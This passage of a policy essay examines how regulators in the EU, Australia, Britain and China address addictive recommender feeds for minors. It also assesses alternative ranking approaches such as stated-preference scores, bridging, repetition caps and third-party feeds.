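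Platforms can also make it hard to keep a non-personalised feed. Facebook and Instagram used to switch users back to the personalised feed after they closed the app. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch member of the European Digital Rights network, sued Meta over this. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered the company to respect Dutch users' choice of feed, and Meta said it would appeal.

### The TikTok and Meta cases

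The European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and published preliminary findings on addictive design on 6 February 2026. It found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its personalised recommender could harm users, and that the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026).

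The Commission based these findings on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, published research, and interviews with experts in fields including behavioural addiction. It found that TikTok's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss, and said parental controls might not work well because they demand time and skill from parents. It wanted TikTok to gradually disable infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

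The Commission said research shows that constantly rewarding users with new videos "may lead to compulsive behaviour". Because the DSA's duties concern risk, the Commission has to show only that the risk was serious and that TikTok did too little to assess or reduce it. Unlike the plaintiff in Los Angeles, it doesn't have to prove that the design harmed a particular child.

Findings on the protection of minors' accounts followed in July, and findings on the ranking of the For You feed followed on 6 November. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials knew of no earlier enforcement action anywhere that directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules,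 including "what I eat in a day" videos. Officials argued that watching hundreds of such videos in a row can damage a young person's wellbeing.

The Commission also concluded that TikTok's remedies don't work. TikTok's "dispersion" techniques were ineffective, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. These findings are consistent with Amnesty International's much smaller test of the same feed. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time.

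An official said the investigators "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", which is encouraging for anyone who worries that learned ranking is too opaque to regulate. But the Commission is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok has the right to examine the evidence, but outside researchers won't be able to repeat the tests.

One of TikTok's experiments has also become controversial. Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old American, took his own life in February 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. According to an internal review that Bloomberg reported and Martin describes, he was in a control group of about 10 percent of users, for whom TikTok had withheld design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects.

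Comparisons like this could provide the missing evidence about minors. In its response to the 2025 guidelines, the Knight-Georgetown Institute asked the Commission for clearer advice on measuring risks to minors, including through "long-term holdout experiments", which keep some users on the old design. The Nasca case is a strong reason to limit these experiments. For example, a regulator could let platforms test whether a chronological feed helps teenagers sleep, but forbid tests that deny children protection from suicide content for years.

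More than two years after the Commission opened its case against TikTok, none of the three sets of findings seems to have led to a final decision.

The Commission began a similar investigation of Meta in May 2024, which also covers addictive design and rabbit holes. In April 2026, it preliminarily found that Meta had failed to adequately assess and reduce the risks of under-13s using Instagram and Facebook, according to Galissaire. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in May that the two apps were failing to enforce their own minimum age (Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Plans New Rules Targeting Addictive Design on TikTok, Meta*). Better age checks would help, but they wouldn't by themselves change what Instagram recommends to a 14-year-old.

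### What the KIDS Act would require

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, short for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy". The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve it. The Commission's best argument for acting now is that countries are setting different ages. France had already passed a ban for under-15s, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban*. In November 2025 the Parliament had called for a minimum age of 16.

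The proposal sets different rules for three age groups:

| Age | Account | Feed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | None. From age 3, a parent may give access through their own account to video services made for young children, for up to an hour a day | No recommendations or personalisation |
| 13 and 14 | A "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises, for up to an hour a day | Ranking limits for minors |
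| 15 to 17 | Their own account, without a parent's permission | Ranking limits for minors |

The ban on independent accounts for under-15s applies only to services that pose a risk, but the definition of risk is broad. Rijo (2026), in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, lists five features, any one of which is enough: livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, recommendations based on profiling, recommendations from outside the user's existing connections, and design that encourages continued use. The German media lawyer Stephan Dreyer observes in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that every popular platform has at least one of these features and that small services get no exemption. A 14-year-old could therefore be barred from having an independent account on a forum such as Lemmy because strangers can contact each other there, even though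 it ranks posts by a published formula.

Dreyer also points out two gaps in the proposal. The age limit applies only to accounts, so a child could still watch YouTube without logging in, although the design rules would apply. The proposal does not cover messaging services at all, even though much of the risk from contact with strangers arises there.

Article 9, on addictive design, would bar social media and video platforms from using designs that are "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors". Galissaire lists examples from the text, including autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back to the app, and rewards that users lose if they don't return regularly. Because "likely" is enough, the Commission wouldn't have to prove what a company intended. California's AB 1709 is narrower because its definition of an addictive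 feature includes the aim of maximising engagement.

Rijo reports that Article 10, which covers ranking, would require a recommender for minors to give most weight to preferences that users state explicitly, and to switch off by default any recommendations based on implicit signals such as viewing time. Platforms could not use data collected outside the service or recommend posts that put minors at risk, including through repetition. They would also have to measure how their recommender affects minors' mental health.

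In the invented example from the first section, a dieting video beat a friend's photo by 0.88 to 0.75 because the girl was likely to watch it to the end. Without the completion term, the photo would win by 0.55 to 0.18. But her viewing time would still shape the feed if the model predicted her likes partly from how long she had watched earlier dieting videos, so an inspector would have to check the model's inputs as well as its weights.

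The ban on risky repetition would matter most if the girl had asked for dieting videos. It would also be the hardest part of Article 10 to enforce, because there is still no accepted limit on such videos. The Commission has been working on the same problem in the TikTok case for more than two years.

How well the default protects a 15-year-old will depend on whether she can change it herself. Officials described the rule to journalists more loosely, as a ban on relying "solely" on engagement signals (Martin). Under that wording, a platform could still rank mostly by viewing time if it added a short survey. Parliament and the member states would need to settle who can change the default and how heavily platforms may weigh viewing time once someone does.

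The EU and California also differ on personalisation. If a girl told an app that she liked running and it filled her feed with running videos, that would be the kind of personalisation the EU proposal favours. In California, the same feed would probably require a parent's consent, because the state's exemption covers requests for particular posts and accounts but not for topics.

Under the EU's proposed Kids Act, the existing Digital Services Act (DSA) authorities would enforce the rules for social media and could fine platforms up to 6 percent of turnover (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*). Very large platforms would have to file audited compliance plans. Von der Leyen says the act reverses the burden of proof, so that "it is for platforms to show they are safe by design".

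### Criticism of the KIDS Act

Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, called the proposal's scope and drafting "little short of chaotic" and said the Commission should withdraw it. *The EU KIDS Act Shows What's Wrong with Europe's Tech Policymaking* (Marsh, 2026) quotes Veale and also finds signs of haste in the official impact analysis, which still contains crossed-out text and an unfinished list of health benefits. Marsh doesn't oppose limits on children's access, but thinks the Commission rushed the proposal to have it ready for von der Leyen's annual speech.

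Marsh's complaints about the evidence are more serious than the errors, which are embarrassing but easy to correct. The Commission presents a survey as support for age limits, although teenagers in it were slightly more likely to choose better enforcement of existing rules (48 percent) than new age restrictions (45 percent). The analysis also cites a report on children's views but omits its finding that 33 percent would feel safer with age restrictions and 45 percent disagreed. It claims that LGBTQ+ children are likely to benefit more than others overall because they would see less hate speech, even though some might lose access to support. The first review isn't scheduled until 2030, so a mistake in that prediction might not be corrected before then.

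Critics also doubt that the EU needs another law. The legal scholar Martin Husovec argues that national rules to protect minors on platforms probably already conflict with Article 28 of the DSA. If so, the Commission could challenge the patchwork of national bans without a new EU law. But that wouldn't make the duties on feeds any more specific. Article 10 of the proposed act would let the Commission take action against a banned default setting without first showing that a platform's whole approach to risk was inadequate. That seems a better reason for the act than the patchwork.

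Most public criticism of the EU Kids Act concerns age checks. The safety rules would apply to every user unless the platform has established that the user is an adult. Platforms would also have six months to find existing accounts that belong to under-15s, and would have to close any account whose owner's age they couldn't establish. They could skip the check if they were already highly confident of the user's age, for example because of when the account was opened. EFF's Christoph Schmon warns in *EU Kids Act Won't Keep the Internet Accountable and Trustworthy* (2026) that the act would undermine all users' privacy. Meineck reports in *So breit ist die Kritik an Alterskontrollen im EU Kids Act* (2026) that the critics also include child protection groups, parents' groups and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. European Digital Rights has opposed mandatory age checks for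 years.

The ranking limits depend much less on age checks than the account ban does. A platform could apply them to everyone and check the age only of adults who wanted recommendations based on viewing time. EPIC proposed a similar approach for New York. The account ban can't work that way, because a platform has to know whether a user is 14 or 15 before letting her have an account.

### The Digital Fairness Act

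The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. This consumer law would apply to people of all ages and cover businesses that sell to them online or offline, including ones that aren't platforms. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions. The term could therefore gain a legal meaning in Europe while psychiatrists still disagree about whether social media addiction exists.

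Article 10 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would forbid online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the wording comes from the Digital Services Act but would apply to every trader with an online interface. The Commission could also add to a list of designs that always count as unfair, without needing a new law. Advertisers could not use profiling to target ads at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, and games would have to switch off paid virtual currencies for minors unless a parent agreed.

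The proposal leaves age checks to the KIDS Act, so the success of each will partly depend on the other. National consumer authorities would do most of the enforcement, but the Commission could investigate infringements that affect much of the EU and fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. The act would apply 12 months after entering into force, which is a short time to redesign so many websites and apps, according to the blog.

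### Australia's age limit and ranking consultation

Since 10 December 2025, platforms in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts. The law covers Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Reddit, among others, and a court can fine a company up to A$49.5 million. Parents can't consent to an exception, but neither they nor their children face penalties.

In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, nearly two for each of the country's roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. The platforms acted quickly, but the total is weak evidence of how many children stopped using social media. Some of the accounts may have been dormant, and the figure leaves out accounts that children opened later with a false age or that platforms failed to find. A survey that asked the same 14-year-olds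 before and after the ban which apps they had used that week would be more informative.

Evasion seems to be a problem. Marsh notes that the Commission, in its analysis for the KIDS Act, acknowledges evidence that the Australian law has had limited impact and cites research that found young people have both the motive and the ability to get around such bans. The Commission still assumes that Europe's age checks will be hard to evade. A ban that some children evade could still help others, especially if enough classmates leave Instagram that the rest lose interest. But children who stay by pretending to be adults may lose the protections that platforms give to teenagers.

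The age limit doesn't change how any feed works. A 14-year-old can still watch recommended videos on YouTube without logging in, and a 16-year-old can open an account and get the same kind of learned feed as an adult. In 2026 the government consulted on a separate law that would require platforms to let users switch off ranking. Adam Mosseri criticised this proposal in September.

The Australian option resembles Article 38 of the DSA and has the same weakness. Far more 16-year-olds may use it if the app saves their choice and puts the switch at the top of the feed than if they have to find it in the settings every day.

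### Britain and China

Britain regulates what children's feeds contain. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, services that children are likely to use have had to protect them from listed kinds of content since July 2025. Under codes from the regulator, Ofcom, the riskier services should keep pornography and posts that encourage suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommendations, and make violent or bullying posts less prominent. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide revenue. This approach deals directly with the worst posts, but a platform has to classify millions of posts, and a lawful "what I eat in a day" video might not fall into a listed category even if a girl sees fifty in a row. LaCasse notes in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that the British government has also announced a ban on accounts for under-16s.

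China combines rules on algorithms with time limits. Since March 2022, regulations have banned recommenders that lead minors into internet addiction and required companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the state. Official guidelines from 2024 describe a "minors' mode" that a parent can switch on across a phone and its apps, with a default limit of one hour a day for most under-16s and two hours for older teenagers. A child can avoid these limits by using a parent's phone. The algorithm rules also require companies to promote "mainstream values", so they help the government control what adults see as well.

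### What each regulator has to prove

The approaches differ most in the evidence that a regulator needs and in how much of the feed a platform has to change.

| Rule | What the regulator must prove | What the platform must change |
|---|---|---|
| EU, DSA Articles 34 and 35 | The company didn't properly assess a serious risk, or did too little about it | Whatever reduces the risk enough, possibly the ranking |
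| EU, KIDS Act Article 10 (proposed) | A minor's feed uses viewing time by default, or repeats risky posts | The signals behind the ranking, and some of the results |
| California, SB 976 | The platform used a known minor's data to choose posts without a parent's consent | The use of personal data |
| Australia, age limit | The company didn't take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts | Sign-up and age checks |
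| Britain, Online Safety Act | The company did too little to protect children from listed kinds of content | Filters, and the ranking of the listed content |
| China, algorithm rules | The recommender leads minors into addiction, or the app lacks required controls | The ranking, and the option to switch it off |

Suppose a fifth of a 15-year-old's feed is lawful dieting videos. In Australia she shouldn't have an account, whatever she watches on it. In California the platform would break the law by using her history to choose the videos without a parent's consent, even if they were about running. In the UK, Ofcom would have to show that the videos encouraged eating disorders. Under the EU's DSA, the Commission could object to the repetition itself. That is closest to what would worry her parents, but it requires the most argument about psychology and about how much protection is enough.

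A rule on inputs should be quicker to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a feed uses viewing time without deciding whether dieting videos are harmful. But a girl could still get a feed full of dieting videos if she follows twenty dieting accounts or has typed "dieting" into a list of interests. The *Youth Personalization Report* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, similarly concludes that no single measure addresses every risk of personalisation and that each has drawbacks. It therefore seems sensible for the KIDS Act to combine a default that inspectors can check with a broader duty to prevent harmful repetition, whatever happens to its age limit.

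## Could feeds for young users be ranked differently?

Most laws on young users' feeds restrict the data behind the ranking or keep children off the platform. A platform could instead keep personalising the feed but rank for something other than engagement, or let someone else do the ranking. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a March 2025 report by a group of researchers and technologists, argues that choosing between today's feeds and non-personalised ones is a "false choice". It recommends that platforms rank minors' feeds for "long-term value" by default. A platform that doesn't know enough about what has long-term value for minors would have to give them a non-personalised feed.

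That fallback would probably apply to most platforms today, because the main published experiments with other kinds of ranking have used adults.

### Changing the score

A platform can change its feed's goal by editing the value function, the weighted sum of predicted responses. In the invented example from the first section, a dieting video scored 0.88 and a friend's photo scored 0.75. Any of three changes would put the photo first.

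| Change to the score | Friend's photo | Dieting video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Add the predicted chance that she would say she wants more posts like this (0.60 for the photo, 0.30 for the video) | 1.35 | 1.18 |
| Multiply a dieting video's score by 0.8 for each one she has already seen that day (one so far) | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Let her mute dieting as a topic | 0.75 | Removed |

The first change requires prediction because no user will answer a question about every post. The platform asks some users about some posts, then trains a model on their answers to estimate the rest. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) accepts such estimates but prefers choices users make in their settings. It defines long-term value by people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences" and suggests using outside surveys to check whether users regret their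 time on the platform or feel they have lost control of it. A teenager who scrolls until 2 a.m. might report regret or a loss of control that her viewing history would not reveal.

### Asking people what they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested how far engagement differs from what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

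Overall, people liked the ranked tweets only slightly better than the newest ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they liked the ranked political tweets less than the newest political tweets (by 0.18). The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (by 0.47). Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

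The researchers then built a third list for each person from the same tweets, giving each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and keeping the top ten. These lists contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking the less hostile tweet first when two were equally wanted largely fixed this. The lists were simulated from only about 20 tweets each, and nobody used them as a feed.

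The same drawback would apply to a teenage girl who asks for more dieting videos. If the model predicted a 0.80 chance of a "yes" for the video instead of 0.30, it would outrank the photo by 1.68 to 1.35. An eating disorder can affect what a girl says she wants as well as what she lingers on. Using stated preferences would help much more if she is trying to recover and can't help pausing on the videos, as some of the young people in the British interviews described.

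### Who decides what "long-term" means?

Platforms already use surveys in ranking, though often not to measure wellbeing. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Meta's researchers tested on the video feed of a large social media platform. After a video, the app asked some users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". The researchers collected 63,708 answers across 18 countries and trained a model to predict the answer for any user and video.

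The model adjusts the ordinary ranking score. If the predicted chance of a favourable answer is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed bonus. If it is below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to the shortfall:

penalty = β × (0.38 − predicted chance)

The paper doesn't give the value of β. If it were 0.8 and the dieting video had a predicted chance of 0.20, the penalty would be 0.8 × 0.18, or about 0.14. The video's score would fall to 0.74, just below the photo's 0.75.

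In a 14-day test, "not interested" taps fell by 2.6 percent and reports of content by 1.36 percent, while sessions per user rose by 0.03 percent. People seem to have got a slightly better feed without using the app less often. But the test did not measure wellbeing, and the paper gives no separate results for minors.

The researchers also asked users whether a video was worth their time. Adding those answers to a model that predicted who would come back the next day left its accuracy at 78 percent, while adding answers about how likely users were to return raised it to 83 percent. A company that wants people back tomorrow therefore has a good reason to ask about returning and ignore whether the time was well spent. A teenager who can't put the app down could truthfully say they are very likely to return.

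A law that required "long-term value" without defining it might allow this. The Knight-Georgetown Institute tries to prevent it by asking that platforms run experiments that leave some users on the old design for at least 12 months, and that they be required to publish the audited results. According to the institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, most platforms don't run such comparisons for longer than a business quarter. A year would be long enough to see whether teenagers grew to like a calmer feed or got bored with it.

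Any new measure will also attract people who try to exploit it. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure changes its meaning once people use it as a goal. Early news recommenders treated a click as proof that a reader valued a story, and publishers learned to write clickbait. If a feed rewarded taps on "show me more", creators would start asking viewers for them. Private surveys of randomly chosen users would be harder to manipulate, because creators wouldn't know whom the platform would survey.

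### Approval across opposed groups

Feeds could also aim to favour posts liked by people who usually disagree, an approach researchers call bridging. The best-known working example is Community Notes, X's system for adding corrections and context to posts. Volunteers write the notes and rate one another's. A note needs support from raters with different viewpoints, so a large majority from one side isn't enough.

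X has published the method. In its basic form, the model explains each rating as a sum:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint) + note's helpfulness

Training finds the values that best fit all the past ratings, so nobody has to label a rater left-wing or right-wing. If only one side rates a note highly, the viewpoint term accounts for most of its support. X decides whether to show a note mainly by using the last term, which is the helpfulness that viewpoint can't explain.

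Suppose 900 raters belong to one camp and 100 to the other. Note A gets votes from 90 percent of the large camp and 10 percent of the small one, 820 in total. Note B gets votes from 60 percent of each, 600 in total. Reddit's old formula would have ranked A higher, but a bridging system would rank B higher.

Community Notes ranks notes, not posts, but a platform could use the idea in a feed by replacing some of the weight on predicted likes with a term for approval shared across groups. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five designs, including one close to this. They recruited 9,386 adults and used a browser extension to alter their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds on desktop computers for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One design, "Diverse Approval", replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans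 and average Democrats would find valuable.

On its own, that design had no statistically clear effect on hostility between the parties. Across all five designs, hostility fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt about their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare this with an earlier ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in which ranking hostile posts lower produced a shift of 2.1 points. The clearest effects in the longer study came from a design that promoted constructive posts while demoting toxic ones, and from one that added news from reliable sources.

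These effects are small. They might be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, because participants still saw the ordinary ranking on their phones and creators had no reason to post anything different. But the study found no effect on wellbeing, and participants reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly with the designs that added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

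The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds for its users, which made a different kind of test possible. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment around the same election with 2,000 American users. Each user got a chronological feed, a feed ranked by predicted engagement, or a feed that demoted people who post constantly and posts likely to be toxic. The engagement feed contained roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more after it. After the election, people with the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did.

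The experiment is encouraging for anyone who wants less hostile feeds, though Northwestern doesn't mention any participants under 18. It is less clear whether bridging would help a 15-year-old who sees too many dieting videos, because Democrats and Republicans may like those videos equally. A bridging score could even promote them.

### Limits on repeated topics

A cap on repetition deals with her problem more directly. With the table's multiplier of 0.8, a dieting video that would have scored 0.88 scores only 0.29 after she has seen five others that day. Unlike a survey, the cap works even if she wants more. It also lets a platform leave single videos alone and limit only runs of similar ones, which are the European Commission's worry about TikTok.

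A video about recovering from anorexia may use the same words as one that promotes it, so a crude cap on the number of videos shown would limit both. The cap also has to cover a long enough period. If the count resets at midnight, a young user could see a few dieting videos every day for a year.

A platform might also drop a cap that made people use the app less. Pixel Envy's *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, a commentary on Bloomberg's report about the Nasca case, notes that TikTok's internal review mentioned measuring the effect on daily active users and "core metrics". It asks whether TikTok would have reversed its changes to reduce repetition if those numbers had fallen. The published excerpts don't show whether it would have, but the same question applies to every voluntary reform of this kind.

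### What it would cost platforms

Companies rank by engagement because it benefits them. Jonathan Stray, who led the five-design experiment, says in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that ranking this way helps keep users over the long term. He adds that it isn't always bad for users, since people spend time on things that matter to them. Platforms also often tie employees' performance reviews to engagement, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, so an engineer who makes teenagers' feeds calmer could lose a bonus.

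Platforms might lose little user time by ranking feeds differently. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the new designs reduced active time by an average of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X, so X's own ranking was not the best available for keeping these people on the site. All of these changes are much smaller than the losses when people switch to a chronological feed, so platforms should find them easier to accept. But if a design stopped a teenager from scrolling for two hours at night, the platform would lose at least some of that time.

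### Controls that teenagers can use

User controls can let a teenager mute a topic, choose subjects she wants to see, or reset her recommendations without waiting for the platform to adopt a new ranking goal. A reset clears the history that shapes her recommendations but doesn't change the value function, so the feed can soon fill up with dieting videos again if she pauses on them. A topic setting lasts longer, provided the platform recognises the topic and applies the setting.

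Some tools offer much finer control. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites one by Kolluri and colleagues that lets people reorder their feeds according to 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness. Few 13-year-olds will want to consider that many. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that only a fraction of users typically adopt controls, and recommends offering them at moments such as sign-up instead of burying them in the settings. People vs Big Tech, a campaign group, would go further and base the default feed only on interests that users declare and on buttons such as "show me less". The EU's proposed KIDS Act takes a similar approach for minors.

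Controls also have to work. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) evaluated the safety tools on Instagram's teen accounts. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, ran the tests in March 2025, and researchers from New York University and Northeastern University checked them that summer. They used accounts they had created, so no real minors took part. They tested 47 of the 53 tools Instagram listed, according to WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says*. Fairplay rated 64 percent of the tested tools (about 30) ineffective and said only 17 percent (eight) worked as Meta described. Meta said the report misrepresented its tools.

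A later evaluation, *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, tested whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. According to an article by its researchers for the Social Science Research Council, 51 of 86 features on four platforms failed. On Snapchat, for example, adults' accounts could find and message teenagers' accounts without restriction.

Campaigners helped to run the Instagram tests, and a strict definition of failure would raise the figures. Many of the tools also concern contact with strangers rather than ranking, so the percentages can't be read as failure rates for feed settings. Still, a company's claim to have changed the goal of teenagers' feeds is much harder to test than a promise to block messages. If outsiders find that simpler protections often fail, they have good reason to want evidence that the feeds have changed.

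### Feeds made by someone else

Since 2023, anyone has been able to build a feed for Bluesky and offer it to other users. Researchers call this kind of outside service middleware. When a user opens such a feed, Bluesky sends her identifier to the feed's server, which returns a ranked list of posts (Greenwood and Garg, *Paper Skygest*, 2026). Bluesky doesn't limit how the server chooses the posts. An eating disorder charity could run a feed for teenagers, and parents who distrusted Instagram's ranking could pick the charity's feed instead.

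Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, collected 88,302 custom feeds on Bluesky and interviewed 24 people who had built feeds and two who made tools for building them. Counting each "like" of a feed as a subscription, the median feed had three subscribers, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. Most of the builders they interviewed used keyword rules, such as including every post with a certain hashtag. They were unpaid and lacked Bluesky's detailed data on users' behaviour. Some who had written filters in a pattern-matching code admitted they didn't fully understand their own filters.

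Personalised feeds are harder to build but possible. Paper Skygest, a feed run by Greenwood and Garg, shows people posts about research papers from accounts they follow. It had about 1,000 users a day in 2025. About half of the users it tracked largely stopped using it after the first week, while the rest kept returning for months at nearly the same rate. Unlike academics looking for papers, bored 14-year-olds often don't know what they want from a feed.

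Neither study is about minors, and opening up the ranking could expose minors to new risks. A stranger who runs a feed learns which accounts open it and when. Someone could use a single keyword rule to build a feed of posts that promote extreme dieting, and it would need no engagement data to be harmful. Because the feed would show everyone the same posts, it would probably fall outside California's and New York's definitions of an addictive feed. A system for teenagers would need somebody to approve the feeds, and whoever did so would have some of the power that middleware is meant to take from platforms.

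### Can anyone see how these feeds work?

Changing the goal of a feed ranked by machine learning doesn't make it easy to interpret. The same kind of model predicts whether a girl will say a video was worth her time and whether she will watch it to the end. Replacing likes with a language model's judgment of what is "constructive" may make the feed more opaque, because the criteria behind that judgment are hidden too.

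Platforms can be much clearer about what their feeds are designed to achieve. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants them to publish the input data and weights their algorithms use, how they measure long-term value, and how they judge the teams that design the feed. The last item is unusual and could be the most revealing, because a platform might publish a large weight for survey answers while still promoting the engineers who increase viewing time.

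Outsiders can inspect some alternative ranking systems. X publishes both the code and the ratings behind Community Notes, so outsiders can rerun the calculation, which they can't do for its main feed. In *MySky*, a September 2026 post on the website of AT Protocol, the open standard behind Bluesky, Stray says his new feed of the same name has a settings panel that shows the whole ranking process as it runs. Researchers and parents could use the panel, though teenagers may never open it.

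### Could a law require a different goal?

American courts would probably be more suspicious of a rule about a feed's goal than of a rule about the data it uses. If a state ordered platforms to promote constructive posts, it would be deciding which speech deserves an audience, as Texas and Florida tried to do. Judge Davila's view that maximising engagement expresses nothing wouldn't help the state much, because the state would be replacing engagement with a goal based on content. A rule to rank posts by what users say they want would be safer, since the state wouldn't be choosing the posts. Even a duty to publish the results of year-long experiments could be challenged, as California's duty to publish the number of minors was.

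Showing every teenager the same ranking would avoid much of this trouble. In a brief for EU policymakers, the Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests that non-personalised feeds should also be ranked for long-term value, based on what users value in aggregate, because chronological feeds can reward people who post constantly. A platform could ask a random sample of teenagers which videos had been worth their time, then rank the videos by their answers. This feed would need no viewing history, so California and New York would probably allow it without a parent's consent, and an auditor could check the ranking against the survey. Teenagers with less common interests, such as the steeplechase, would have to search for those videos because too few others would vote for them.
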